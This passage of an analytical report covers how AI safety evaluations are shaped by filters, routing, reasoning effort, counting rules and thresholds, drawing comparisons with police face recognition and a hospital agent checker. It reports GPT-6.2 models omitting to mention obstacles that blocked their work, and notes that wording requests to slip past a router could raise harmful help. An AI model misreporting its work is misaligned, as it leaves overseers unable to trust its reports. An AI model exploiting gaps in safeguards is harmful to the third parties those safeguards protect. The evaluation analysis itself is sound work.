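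A system prompt can make up for a fault that the model still has. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Codex users get those instructions automatically, but a developer who builds a different agent on the same model has to write similar ones and should probably expect the higher rate of omissions until then.

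Routing can change which model an evaluation measures. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Suppose a product like this diverts 90% of dangerous requests, and that the stronger model would give useful help with 50% of them and the weaker one with 10%. A test of the product would find useful help in

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

of cases. That is the right figure for people who ask plainly, but someone who learned to word requests so that the router missed them could get help half the time.

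Evaluators can easily set reasoning effort by accident. Microsoft's guide to using Claude models lists low, medium and high effort, plus a "max" level for some models. It also lists an adaptive mode, in which the model reasons more or less depending on the request, so two prompts in one test may get different amounts of reasoning. The guide's example code sets the effort to max, and an evaluator who copied it could easily test a different setup from the one customers get by default. More reasoning might help a model recognize a harmful request or help it carry one out, so evaluators have to measure the effect.

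The account used for testing can also affect the results. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flagged an evaluator for sending hundreds of harmful requests, the evaluator would test a more cautious model than ordinary users get.

### Default filters at Google and Microsoft

Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. Each filter can be set to "Off", "Block few", "Block some" or "Block most". "Block some", which was once the default, stops content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe.

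| Date | Default for Gemini's adjustable filters |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Block some, in all categories |
| September 24, 2024 | No filters on the two Gemini 1.5 models released that day |
| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models and Block some for the others, with exceptions for election-related content |
| October 2026 | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models |

The first and third rows give the defaults listed in Google's documentation on those dates, so the changes may have come earlier. A test script that sets no filter would have run with a medium filter in July 2024, but would run with no adjustable filter on a current model.

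The September 2024 release makes before-and-after comparisons especially difficult. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, announced that the new models refused less and came without default filters. Anyone who compared the old and new versions at their defaults would probably have found fewer refusals, but could not have told how much of the drop came from the model. Separating the two effects would take four tests, running each version with and without the filters.

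Google now justifies the Off setting by citing the models' "inherent safety", and says that their ordinary behavior covers most uses. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, says that built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons are always active, so even with the setting Off, an ordinary customer can't test Gemini completely unfiltered.

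The default can also depend on where someone uses the model. In November 2025, Google applied its strictest setting to election-related content for most models, but only in AI Studio, its website for trying them out. For cloud customers, Google's *Safety and content filters* gives Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later, though one example on the same page still labels "block medium and above" as the default. Evaluators who want no filter should explicitly set it to Off rather than rely on the documentation.

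Two Google Cloud customers can choose the same threshold and get different results if one uses the API and the other uses the website. The API normally uses two scores, one for the probability that the content is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be, and blocks the content if either reaches the threshold. The website uses only the probability score. At a medium threshold, the API would block an answer with low probability and medium severity, but the website would let it through.

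By default, Microsoft filters prompts and answers for OpenAI's models for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates as medium or high severity. It does not say when it adopted this default. The filter lets through "I hate you! You are so stupid", which Microsoft gives as an example of low-severity hate. A statement that old people should not be hired counts as medium, so the filter should block it. Medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide that do not endorse it. The filter could therefore stop a history teacher's chatbot from answering ordinary questions, even if the OpenAI model would have answered them.

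According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can change a filter's threshold, but turning a filter off requires approval. As of December 2025, only "managed" customers could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. An independent evaluator without that status could loosen the filter to block only high-severity content, but could not turn it off for the test.

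Microsoft also applies the medium default to text models from its catalog that customers use through its serverless option. Claude models were an exception in the May 2026 guide, which told developers to configure content safety themselves. A study that compared a GPT model with a Claude model through Microsoft's service without changing any settings would therefore compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. If the GPT model appeared to refuse more often, the filter alone might explain the difference.

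### How much does a filter change the result?

Neither company's guides to these filters report how much the filters change refusal or harm rates. Readers can't work this out from the filters' error rates alone, because the filters and the model may catch the same requests.

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests, and an input filter blocks 80% of all harmful requests. If the filter is equally likely to block requests the model would answer and requests it would refuse, the product's harm rate is 2%, which is 10% of the 20% that the filter lets through. The rate stays at 10% if the filter blocks only blatant requests that the model would have refused anyway, and it falls to zero if the filter blocks every request the model would have answered.

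The same uncertainty applies to harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% of them and the filter blocks 5%, the product rejects between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

An evaluator can measure the overlap by running the same requests with the filter on and off. Generating the answers only once is often better, because two runs can differ by chance. Google's Block none setting lets the content through but still returns the adjustable filters' ratings, so the evaluator can work out which answers each threshold would have blocked. The Off setting returns no ratings, so it can't be used this way. Google restricts Block none for some cloud customers, and Microsoft requires approval for its similar "annotate only" mode.

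This method works best for single questions. In a longer conversation, a block changes what happens next, since the user may rephrase the request or give up. The results may not apply to other languages either. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for these four kinds of harm on eight languages, including English, German and Japanese, and warns that quality may vary in others.

### Is a blocked request a refusal?

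An evaluator trying to find out what the model does needs to know whether the model declined or a filter stopped the answer, even though the difference matters little to the user.

The software doesn't always make the difference obvious. When Google Cloud blocks an answer, it returns no text and a code giving the reason. The newer interface in Google's Gemini API guide returns an error instead. A script that skips errors would leave blocked requests out of the results. A judge that treats any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful would count an empty reply as a successful attack.

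In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each on the same security task. The software logged a refusal if a model labeled its own answer as one, or if Google's or OpenAI's service reported blocking an answer on safety grounds. It logged no blocks by either service. This is weak evidence about Gemini's filters, because the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google's adjustable filters are off by default for that generation.

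The software also recorded most errors from Anthropic's service as refusals, so an earlier draft of the study wrongly gave Claude Sonnet 4 a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were overload errors from Anthropic's servers. These errors made up 8% of the 1,135 calls to Claude but cut short 39 of its 100 runs.

The treatment of those 39 runs also decides how capable Claude looks. It completed the whole task in the other 61. If the interrupted runs count as failures, Claude's success rate is 61%, well below the 85% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If they don't count, Claude succeeded in all 61 remaining runs and comes out ahead. (Neither comparison is entirely fair, because the software left Claude at its default temperature and set a lower one for Gemini.)

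Leaving out server failures is reasonable because they presumably have nothing to do with the content of a request. Refusals and filter blocks depend on the content, so leaving them out can distort the result. Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 100 harmful requests. The chatbot gives 60 harmful answers and refuses 20 requests, a filter blocks 15, and the server fails on five.

| Counting rule | Refusal rate | Harm rate |
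|---|---|---|
| Count everything without an answer as a refusal | 40% | 60% |
| Leave out server failures and count blocks as refusals | 37% | 63% |
| Leave out server failures and blocks | 25% | 75% |
| Leave out server failures, blocks and refusals | none left to count | 100% |

The second rule suits a test of the product. The third may misstate the harm rate of the model alone, because the 15 blocked requests were probably among the most obviously harmful, and the model might have declined them too. Depending on how it would have responded, its harm rate without the filter could be from 63% to 79%. The evaluator would need to rerun those requests with the filter off to find out.

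A test of ability may need a different rule for refusals. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scored language models' security work against expert solutions. In a test like that, counting a refusal as a wrong answer could make a cautious model look incapable. One way to avoid this is to rerun refused cases and leave out any that the model keeps refusing.

Rerunning a refused case gives the model more chances to comply. A model that refuses 80% of the time has a 67% chance of answering at least once in five independent attempts. Results obtained this way can show what the model is able to do, but not how often it refuses.

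Leaving out the remaining refusals can also favor a model that attempts only easy tasks. If one model attempts 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30, it scores 75%. If another attempts all 100 and solves 60, it scores 60%, even though it solved twice as many. Comparing the two only on tasks that both attempted would be fairer.

### Which setup answers which question?

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
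| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The model without filters or routing, with high reasoning effort and many attempts |
| What do ordinary users experience? | The chat app as the company ships it, usually with one attempt per request |
| What risk does a developer take on? | The developer's own product, including its system prompt and filters, through the same cloud service |
| Is a new version of the model safer than the old one? | Both versions with the same system prompt, filters and effort |

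In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as bare models, with safeguards off, and found that both could break into its hardest simulated company network. A result like this helps in deciding how strong the safeguards need to be. It does not show how often a customer would get the same help from the product, because the safeguards might stop most attempts.

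Switching off the filters is usually not enough to test a model's worst-case ability, because the model has still been trained to refuse and may decline dangerous tasks it is capable of doing. An outside evaluator may need the company to provide a version that refuses less, or to switch off protections that customers can't change.

Testing through the API is easier to automate than testing in a chat app, but the API may lack the app's system prompt, filters or routing. API results could therefore be too high or too low for the app's ordinary users. Researchers could check a sample of the same requests in the app before applying API results to those users.

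A vendor's test of its chat app may include protections that developers' own products lack. A company that builds a homework helper on Gemini and leaves the adjustable filters off should test that setup, using the product's own instructions and questions children are likely to ask. It should also test the "Block some" setting, since a moderate increase in refusals might be acceptable in a children's product.

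### Should evaluators test at the defaults?

Testing a product at its default settings shows what customers get if they change nothing. It also prevents evaluators from choosing a setting that makes the product look especially safe or dangerous.

An API's default settings aren't always meant for a finished product. Google said in 2024 that it was leaving Gemini's filters off by default so that developers could choose a suitable configuration. It is fair to test Gemini without filters to find out what developers get if they don't change the settings, but not to assume that every app built on Gemini runs that way.

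Defaults are also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because a determined person can look for the version with the weakest safeguards. Suppose the same model answers 2% of harmful requests in its chat app, 5% through a reseller that adds a filter and 10% through an API without one. If anyone can open an API account, the 10% figure is the most relevant to misuse, even if nearly all users are on the app. Testing at the defaults would reveal that figure only if the tests included the API, and not even then if the API filtered requests by default but let customers turn the filter off.

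Evaluators often have the resources to test both the default filter setting and the most permissive one available to customers. If the harm rate is low at both, the choice of setting matters little for that set of requests. If it is low only at the default, the product's safety depends on a setting that a customer can change.

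## Who should choose the operating point, and on what grounds?

No party is well placed to choose an operating point alone. Measuring the errors at each setting takes technical knowledge, but deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss is a value judgment, and the people who make it are often not harmed by either error. It is probably best for an independent evaluator to measure the errors, a public body to limit errors that affect outsiders, and the operator to choose a setting within those limits.

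### Two rules for setting a threshold

One standard rule compares the costs of the two errors. Suppose a case has a probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of one false alarm. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of one miss. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

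The threshold is 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad. A developer who keeps the usual 0.5 on a well-calibrated classifier is therefore treating a wrongly blocked message as just as bad as a harmful one that gets through, perhaps without having thought about it. Choosing 0.8 means treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss.

The formula needs calibrated probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to Amazon's similarity scores or its advice to use a 99% threshold. With uncalibrated scores, an operator can instead add up the harm done by the errors at each threshold. For example, suppose the filter with a loose and a strict setting checks 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful. The loose setting misses 250 fewer harmful messages than the strict one but wrongly flags 4,752 more harmless ones, so it is better only if a miss does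 more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one message in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would have to do about 192 times as much harm.

The other standard rule is to set a tolerable false positive rate and then catch as much as possible within it. Nobody has to quantify the harm of a miss, which is an advantage when the miss could be a rare disaster. For example, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of its guidance on live face recognition, advises that in most scenarios no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras should set off a false alert.

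That limit is very loose for a large force. It would have allowed the Metropolitan Police about 3,000 false alerts in 2024–25, when the force had only ten. If the force had reached the limit with the same number of correct alerts, about 59% of its alerts would have been wrong.

The College also warns forces not to focus too much on recognizing everyone on the watchlist, because they might then get more false alerts than they can manage. That concern is about police workload, and a limit based on the harm to people whom officers wrongly stop could be quite different.

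### Who bears the errors?

Neither rule accounts for who suffers from each error. A force with a 3% limit on false positives could have searched the national police database at a threshold of 0.80, where the National Physical Laboratory measured a false positive rate of 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. Applying the limit to each group separately would have ruled out that threshold, but it would also have led to more misses.

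The cost rule has a similar problem, because it adds up harms to different people as if one person bore them all. Courts don't always do this. In the High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) recall a 2020 appeal over live face recognition in South Wales. The Court of Appeal found that the cameras had a negligible effect on the privacy of a passer-by whom police did not stop, and that the number of other people affected did not give this effect more weight. The cost rule would multiply the small effect by the number of people scanned.

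The same person can also have an interest in avoiding both errors. The judges describe how the Met's cameras wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants, to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. Thompson was therefore both the person police wrongly stopped and the alleged victim of the man they were looking for. Officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

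### Five candidates for making the choice

Vendors are a good source of error rates, provided someone else checks them, but poor judges of which errors a police force should accept. They know their scores best because they can test a system on more data than most customers have, and they know when an update changes the scores. But they can't know every use of the product, and they have an interest in making it look good. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, report from interviews that a rigorous evaluation can take up to 30% of a police project's budget. They worry that forces will rely on cheaper assurances from suppliers instead.

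The police force or company that uses the system knows much more about what happens after a match, so it can judge how far its staffing and procedures limit the harm from false matches. The College therefore has a senior officer in each force decide how many false alerts are acceptable.

However, a force benefits from extra correct matches, while strangers suffer much of the harm from false ones. When British forces asked in 2024 to return to their old threshold, the people it put at greater risk did not know that police were making the decision. A force may also overestimate how well its staff catch mistakes. Oswald and colleagues cite research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who found that when officers disagreed about a live match, they usually accepted the computer's match and tried to stop the person. Lawsuits can make a force pay for some errors, and the Met settled with Thompson.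 But most people who lose a few minutes to a wrongful stop are unlikely to sue.

An independent evaluator has less reason to favor either kind of error and can measure both at many thresholds. But it has no special authority to decide which matters more, and a setting it tests can easily become the accepted standard. Supporters of live face recognition point to the National Physical Laboratory's finding of no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. Vickers reports in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* that Fussey objected that this conclusion had a "weak statistical basis" because it came from only seven false matches.

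A regulator or legislature can set one rule for every force and answer to the public for it. Oswald and colleagues found that the 43 forces in England and Wales often worked on the same technical problems separately and bought incompatible tools, a problem that a single rule would address. But a law that required a fixed score, such as 0.8, would be a mistake, because companies use different scales and an update can change what a score means on the same scale. A limit on error rates in a specified test would last longer, as would a rule about how forces may change their thresholds.

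The people affected know best how a wrongful stop or an unsolved crime harms them. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies in England and Wales. In *Home Office Consultation*, he proposes a standing panel of community groups and other stakeholders to advise the regulator. A panel would be more useful than a survey about whether people approve of face recognition, because its members would have time to learn what each threshold does. They might still disagree, because someone who fears being misidentified and someone whose attacker is still free have reasons to want different thresholds. A panel also can't represent everyone, and police can ignore its advice.

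### Are some uses unacceptable at any setting?

Choosing an operating point assumes that some setting is good enough. The ACLU objected to police tracking people at any threshold, and Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a ban on live face recognition on the grounds that no regulation could make it acceptable. Some of Statewatch's objections are about errors and bias, which a better setting could reduce. But it also objects to checking everyone who passes a camera against a list of suspects, which it considers a reversal of the presumption of innocence. Even a threshold that produced no false alerts would not resolve this objection, because the cameras would scan just as many people.

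The cost rule can't settle the disagreement. If scanning the public is harmful in itself, the harm is the same at every threshold, so it affects whether police should use the cameras at all but not which threshold is best. They would need to find the best threshold and then ask whether the benefits outweigh the remaining errors and the harm of scanning everyone.

The Home Office says that overall crime in the area of the Croydon face recognition pilot was 10.5% lower than in the previous year, though other things may have contributed to the fall. It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were presumably correct matches as well. Whether stopping them was useful supervision or an unjustified intrusion depends on who should be on the watchlist,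 which is a separate decision from where to set the match threshold.

Others support police use under stronger rules. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) backs use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent, with effective safeguards. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, wants an independent body to set and enforce standards. For people who object mainly to errors, ten false alerts among three million faces is a strong argument that a well-chosen setting can work, but it is a much weaker argument for people who object to the scanning itself.

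### What does British law say about thresholds?

Britain has no law specifically for police face recognition. Forces have to follow data protection, equality and human rights law, but Vickers, writing in autumn 2025, notes that they are technically free to choose any sensitivity they like. The government has since promised a specific law but has not yet passed it.

The High Court did not restrict that freedom when it ruled on the Met's policy in April 2026. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over why and where they used live cameras, and whom they looked for. The court dismissed the case, and Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow. The claimants did not dispute the use of a preset match score or argue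 that the policy was disproportionate. Holgate and Farbey quote six conditions the Met must meet before using the cameras, none of which specifies a threshold or an error rate.

On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for a new law. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will create an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body will also advise on standards, according to the Home Office's announcement, and the government will consult it when writing a legal code of practice. If a police force broke the rules, the body could take action that might end in a court injunction against using the technology.

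The announcement does not mention match thresholds. Under the arrangement it describes, ministers would probably decide whether to limit thresholds or error rates, and the watchdog would enforce any limits, though ministers could also leave the choice to police forces. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government wants systems to be properly evaluated and kept under review, but someone will still have to decide which results are good enough.

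Webster had asked for a stronger regulator that would own and update the codes of practice. He also wanted evaluations to compare results at different thresholds, and careful audits of the thresholds police use and the errors that result. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on November 17, he welcomed the government's plan but asked who would judge individual uses of the technology and how national technical standards would emerge. It will remain unclear who has the final say over thresholds until the government answers those questions, perhaps in its Police Reform Bill.

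Oswald and colleagues make the most detailed proposal. They want legally binding codes to cover how police may change match thresholds, which error rates they must monitor, and what values should guide the choice, with the regulator reviewing changes. They also argue that a liberal society should set thresholds conservatively because it gives priority to not convicting the innocent. This argument applies better to live cameras than to database searches, where a match should only start an investigation.

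Their proposal would nevertheless put most database searches under lighter supervision than live cameras. Police would need the regulator's approval before using live cameras, but for database searches they would generally only have to follow the code, register their test results and notify the regulator. The review of threshold changes would be especially important for database searches, because both the large bias and the threshold reversal involved them.

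Civil society groups focused more on whether police should be allowed to use the technology at all. Vickers reports that Liberty, a British civil liberties group, wants police to get a warrant from independent commissioners for each use of live cameras. Statewatch would prefer a ban, but says that if the government allows exceptions, an independent body should be able to refuse any request and should publish statistics on its decisions. Such a body could also set a maximum false-alert rate as a condition of approval.

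### ClinGuard's procedure for choosing a threshold

Whoever chooses the operating point, a documented procedure makes the choice easier for others to check. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for hospitals. The software it describes, also called ClinGuard, checks an AI agent's proposed actions, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility, before the agent can carry them out. Some checks require the software to interpret written notes. If its confidence in an interpretation is below a cut-off, it requests a revision or refers the case to staff. A higher cut-off therefore makes ClinGuard more cautious, unlike a content filter, which becomes more lenient as its threshold rises.

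The procedure has six steps:

1. The hospital starts with a cut-off of 0.9 in "shadow mode", in which ClinGuard records its verdicts but carries out no actions.
2. Staff collect at least a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit.
3. Clinicians who did not write the rules for the task judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cut-off. The hospital keeps a record of their disagreements, which may mean that the rules are unclear.
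4. The person responsible for the task weighs unnecessary alerts against misses, chooses a cut-off and records the reason.
5. After a review, the agent can begin to act with human approval. If signs of alert fatigue pass a set limit, the cut-off goes back to shadow mode and clinicians judge new cases.
6. The hospital recalibrates the cut-off whenever the rules, the policies or the AI model change.

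The person responsible can choose only within a permitted range, and a safety and operations board has to approve any change. The hospital also records who approved the setting, which cases the clinicians judged and when it last recalibrated. This procedure divides the decision among several people and leaves a record for later investigators, but it gives patients no say.

Extra cases near the cut-off are useful because those are the ones that moving it slightly would affect. But a few hundred cases are too few to rule out mistakes that happen less than about 1% of the time. A sample concentrated near the cut-off could also leave out mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

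No hospital has yet used ClinGuard in live care. Wu and colleagues tested the software on past and synthetic patient records, but it approved no transactions, partly because the records lacked required documents. The tests therefore can't show whether the procedure leads to a good cut-off. The researchers plan a trial at Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina.

Shadow mode could still have helped British police in 2024. They could have recorded what the higher threshold would return while officers kept using the old one, and found out which leads they would lose before switching.

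### Would the procedure work for language model filters?

Some of ClinGuard's steps would work for language model filters with little change. A company can record why it chose a threshold and test it again after each model update.

Shadow mode is harder to copy for chatbots. During a hospital's trial, staff keep doing the work themselves, so a bad cut-off does no harm. If a chatbot's filter only recorded what it would have blocked, harmful answers would reach users. A company that already has a filter can keep the old threshold in force while it records what a new one would do. A new product has no old threshold, so it would be safer to start with a strict setting based on stored test prompts and loosen it if it blocks too many harmless requests.

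Finding cases to judge is also harder, because harmful requests can be rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none. Choosing conversations near the threshold would find more, but would miss harmful ones that the filter scored as clearly safe. The company would have to add known harmful prompts, which may differ from what real users write. Its reviewers might also disagree about what counts as harmful, and would have to read private conversations.

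Hospitals and chatbots differ most in whom errors affect. In a hospital, both kinds of error can affect the same patient, since a false alarm may delay a discharge and a miss may send the patient to an unsuitable facility. With a chatbot, a false alarm affects the user, such as a nurse who can't get an answer about overdoses. A miss may harm someone who has never used the chatbot, such as the target of a threat it helped to write.

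Users can complain about false alarms or switch to another chatbot, but the target of a threat may never find out that a chatbot was involved, so the company may hear about only a small share of its misses. Suppose a wrongly blocked message does 1 unit of harm, and a miss does 9 units of harm to the company and 990 to other people. If the company counted only the harm to itself from misses, the cost rule would give it a threshold of 10%. Counting the harm to everyone would lower the threshold to 0.1%, making the filter much stricter. A company can also be too strict. If it fears a scandal more than losing a few users, it may block harmless questions about a whole subject.

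ClinGuard's permitted range offers a partial solution. For serious harms to third parties, a regulator could set maximum miss and false positive rates on a test that it controls, and the company could choose any threshold that meets both. If no threshold met both, the company would need a better filter or the regulator would have to decide which limit to relax. A filter for swearing in private chats needs an outside limit much less, because either error mainly affects the user, who could reasonably choose the setting.

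## What should an evaluation disclose so that its results can be compared?

An evaluation should disclose every setting that could change its error rates, and enough of the underlying data for others to calculate the result at a different setting. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two results differ because of the systems or the operating points. Face recognition testers have a detailed international standard for this. Language model tests have more settings to report, and researchers agree less about which ones matter.

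### Three ways to make results comparable

Evaluators could publish the whole curve so that buyers can look up the error rates at any threshold they might use. But if two systems' curves cross, neither system is better at every threshold.

A second option is to hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. In the English test of guard models by Tasawong and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service and ShieldGemma 2B happened to have the same false positive rate. OpenAI's service had higher recall, so it was clearly better at that rate. Few other pairs in the test are as easy to compare, because the false positive rates ranged from 5% to 46%.

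The third option is to test every system at the setting its users will have. This shows the performance users will get, but the results depend on both the system's quality and the choice of default, so a vendor could rise in the ranking just by changing the default. A tester who publishes the curve of results across settings and marks the default on it shows readers both the system's quality and its performance at the default.

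### How NIST fixes the false positive rate

NIST can't use the same threshold for every face recognition program because their scores are on different scales. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (NIST, updated December 2025) says that some developers use scores from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and that the scale often changes between versions. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the scores from four programs that compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart.

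| Program | Score | Chance that two strangers would score as high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | less than 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | Failed match |
| Cogent Thales, 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | Failed match |

NEC's score is higher than Paravision's but is much weaker evidence of a match. Programs can be compared on the third column but not the second.

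An article in the trade publication Biometric Update, *Thales makes strong debut in NIST's FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark*, praises Innovatrics for a "dramatic reduction" in its threshold, from 2,422,541 to 0.916 at the same false positive rate. The company had more likely changed its scoring scale, which would not show whether its accuracy had improved.

To compare face search programs, NIST sets each program's threshold so that the same share of searches for people not in the gallery, such as one in 1,000, returns someone. It then searches for people who are in the gallery and counts how many each program misses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) did this with a gallery of 12 million people. At one false positive per 1,000 searches, the two best programs missed 3% to 5% of the people they should have found, and all the others shown missed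 more than 8%. With no threshold, the best programs failed to put the right person first in about 0.1% of searches. NIST publishes both error rates because an investigator who reviews a list of candidates needs the rate without a threshold, while an automatic gate depends on the rate with one.

The choice of fixed rate can also change the ranking. In May 2026, NIST reported that one iris recognition program, searching with a single eye, missed 1.2% of people when false positives were allowed in 1% of searches and 11.3% when they were allowed in only 0.1%. With both eyes, the miss rate rose only from 0.51% to 0.61%. In *IREX 10*, its continuing test of iris recognition, NIST picks each developer's most accurate program by the miss rate at 1%. A different program could be better at a stricter setting, so a customer who needs one should also check the results at that setting.

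A comparison of demographic groups within one system has to use the same threshold for every group and let both error rates vary. Fixing the false positive rate would instead give each group its own threshold, but NIST points out that a real system usually has a single threshold for everyone.

The makeup of the gallery also matters. In an example from NIST, one program returned a false match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. The gallery had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches are rare and stay within each group, dividing each group's false match rate by its size in the gallery gives a rate per comparison. That rate is about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African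 women. The size of each group in the gallery therefore explains most of the difference between 200 and 19, but little of the gap between either group and Eastern European women.

### What the biometric testing standard requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, requires testers of any search system to declare the number of people in the gallery, the number of candidates the system may return, and the threshold. They must also report both error rates over the range of thresholds tested, and the thresholds recommended for the intended use if those differ from the ones tested. Anyone repeating the ACLU's experiment under this standard would have to report that the test used a threshold of 80% and that Amazon recommends 99% for police.

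The standard discourages single-number summaries, including the area under the ROC curve. A tester who still wants an overall figure must base it on how the system is actually used, for example on the consequences of the two types of error, and explain the calculation.

Some of ISO/IEC's less prominent rules would help language model testers. Testers who combine failed captures with recognition errors must explain how they did it. Chatbot testers should likewise explain how they count blocked requests and server errors. If testers correct a mistake in the data, their records should also show the original value. This is useful in cases like Erdem's study, which first recorded server errors as refusals by Claude.

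The standard is weaker on uncertainty. It says that testers must estimate the uncertainty in their results, but lists reporting it as optional. It does offer two quick rules for independent trials:

- If *n* trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.
- To be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs at least 30 errors.

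By the second rule, testing a chatbot that answers harmfully 1% of the time takes about 3,000 answers. Estimating an error rate to within 50% takes only 11 errors. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software had about eight false positives at a threshold of 0.85, too few for even that estimate.

### A disclosure form for language models

A language model test has no single threshold that an evaluator can adjust to give every model the same false positive rate. The evaluator can still report how often each model refuses harmless requests, so that a model can't look safe just by refusing everything. The closest equivalent to a full curve is a plot of the any-of-*k* rate for every *k* up to the number of answers already collected.

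Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for attack success rates:

1. Define what the test measures, including what counts as success, which requests are of interest, and what the attacker knows and can do.
2. Compare only rates that measure the same thing, so that a one-shot rate is not set against an any-of-392 rate.
3. Check that answering the test's requests would really be harmful.
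4. Report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack, and correct for them if they differ much.

The third is easy to overlook. One set of requests they checked included ten about political activities, all supposedly against OpenAI's rules. They found that only one of the ten would clearly break the rules if answered, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on those ten is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the evaluator discloses every other setting.

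The form below turns these recommendations, and the settings that affected results in earlier tests, into a list. The test is invented.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model A, version of October 1, 2026, tested October 12–14 through the vendor's API |
| System prompt and filters | No system prompt; vendor's filter at its default, medium |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 and medium reasoning effort, both defaults; answers of up to about 750 words |
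| Requests | 500 harmful and 500 harmless, all published |
| Attempts | Ten answers to each request, with no attack added |
| How answers are combined | One-shot rate and any-of-10 rate |
| Judge | Named model and version at temperature 0, with published instructions; a score of 0.5 or more counts as harmful |
| Judge's errors | People labeled 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers from Model A; the judge caught 180 and wrongly flagged 4 |
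| Missing answers | Blocked requests count as refusals; server errors were rerun |
| Results | One-shot harm rate 5.0%; any-of-10 rate 24%; 6% of answers to harmless requests were refusals |
| Records | Every answer, score and verdict available to other researchers |

A reader can tell from the form that much of the 24% could be the judge's mistakes. The judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, so if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of ten answers for 18% of requests even if Model A never gave a harmful answer. Correcting the one-shot rate for the judge's errors gives 3.4%. But the 2% comes from four mistakes in 200 harmless answers, which is consistent with a false positive rate from about 0.5% to 5%, so the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from about 5% down to zero. The evaluator should label more answers before collecting more from the model. By the rule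 of 30 errors, about 1,500 harmless answers would be enough to measure the judge's false positive rate reasonably well.

The last row matters because a summary usually can't be corrected later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the data others had saved was not detailed enough to reanalyze. They also found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

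Disclosure helps others find unfair comparisons, though it doesn't prevent them. Chouldechova's team could tell that the 89% and 31% success rates measured different things because Yangsibo Huang's team had described how many answers it collected for each attack.

### How many answers does each request need?

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen bases his advice on how often the verdict from a few Llama 3.1 8B answers matched the majority verdict from five answers.

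| Temperature | One answer per prompt | Three answers per prompt |
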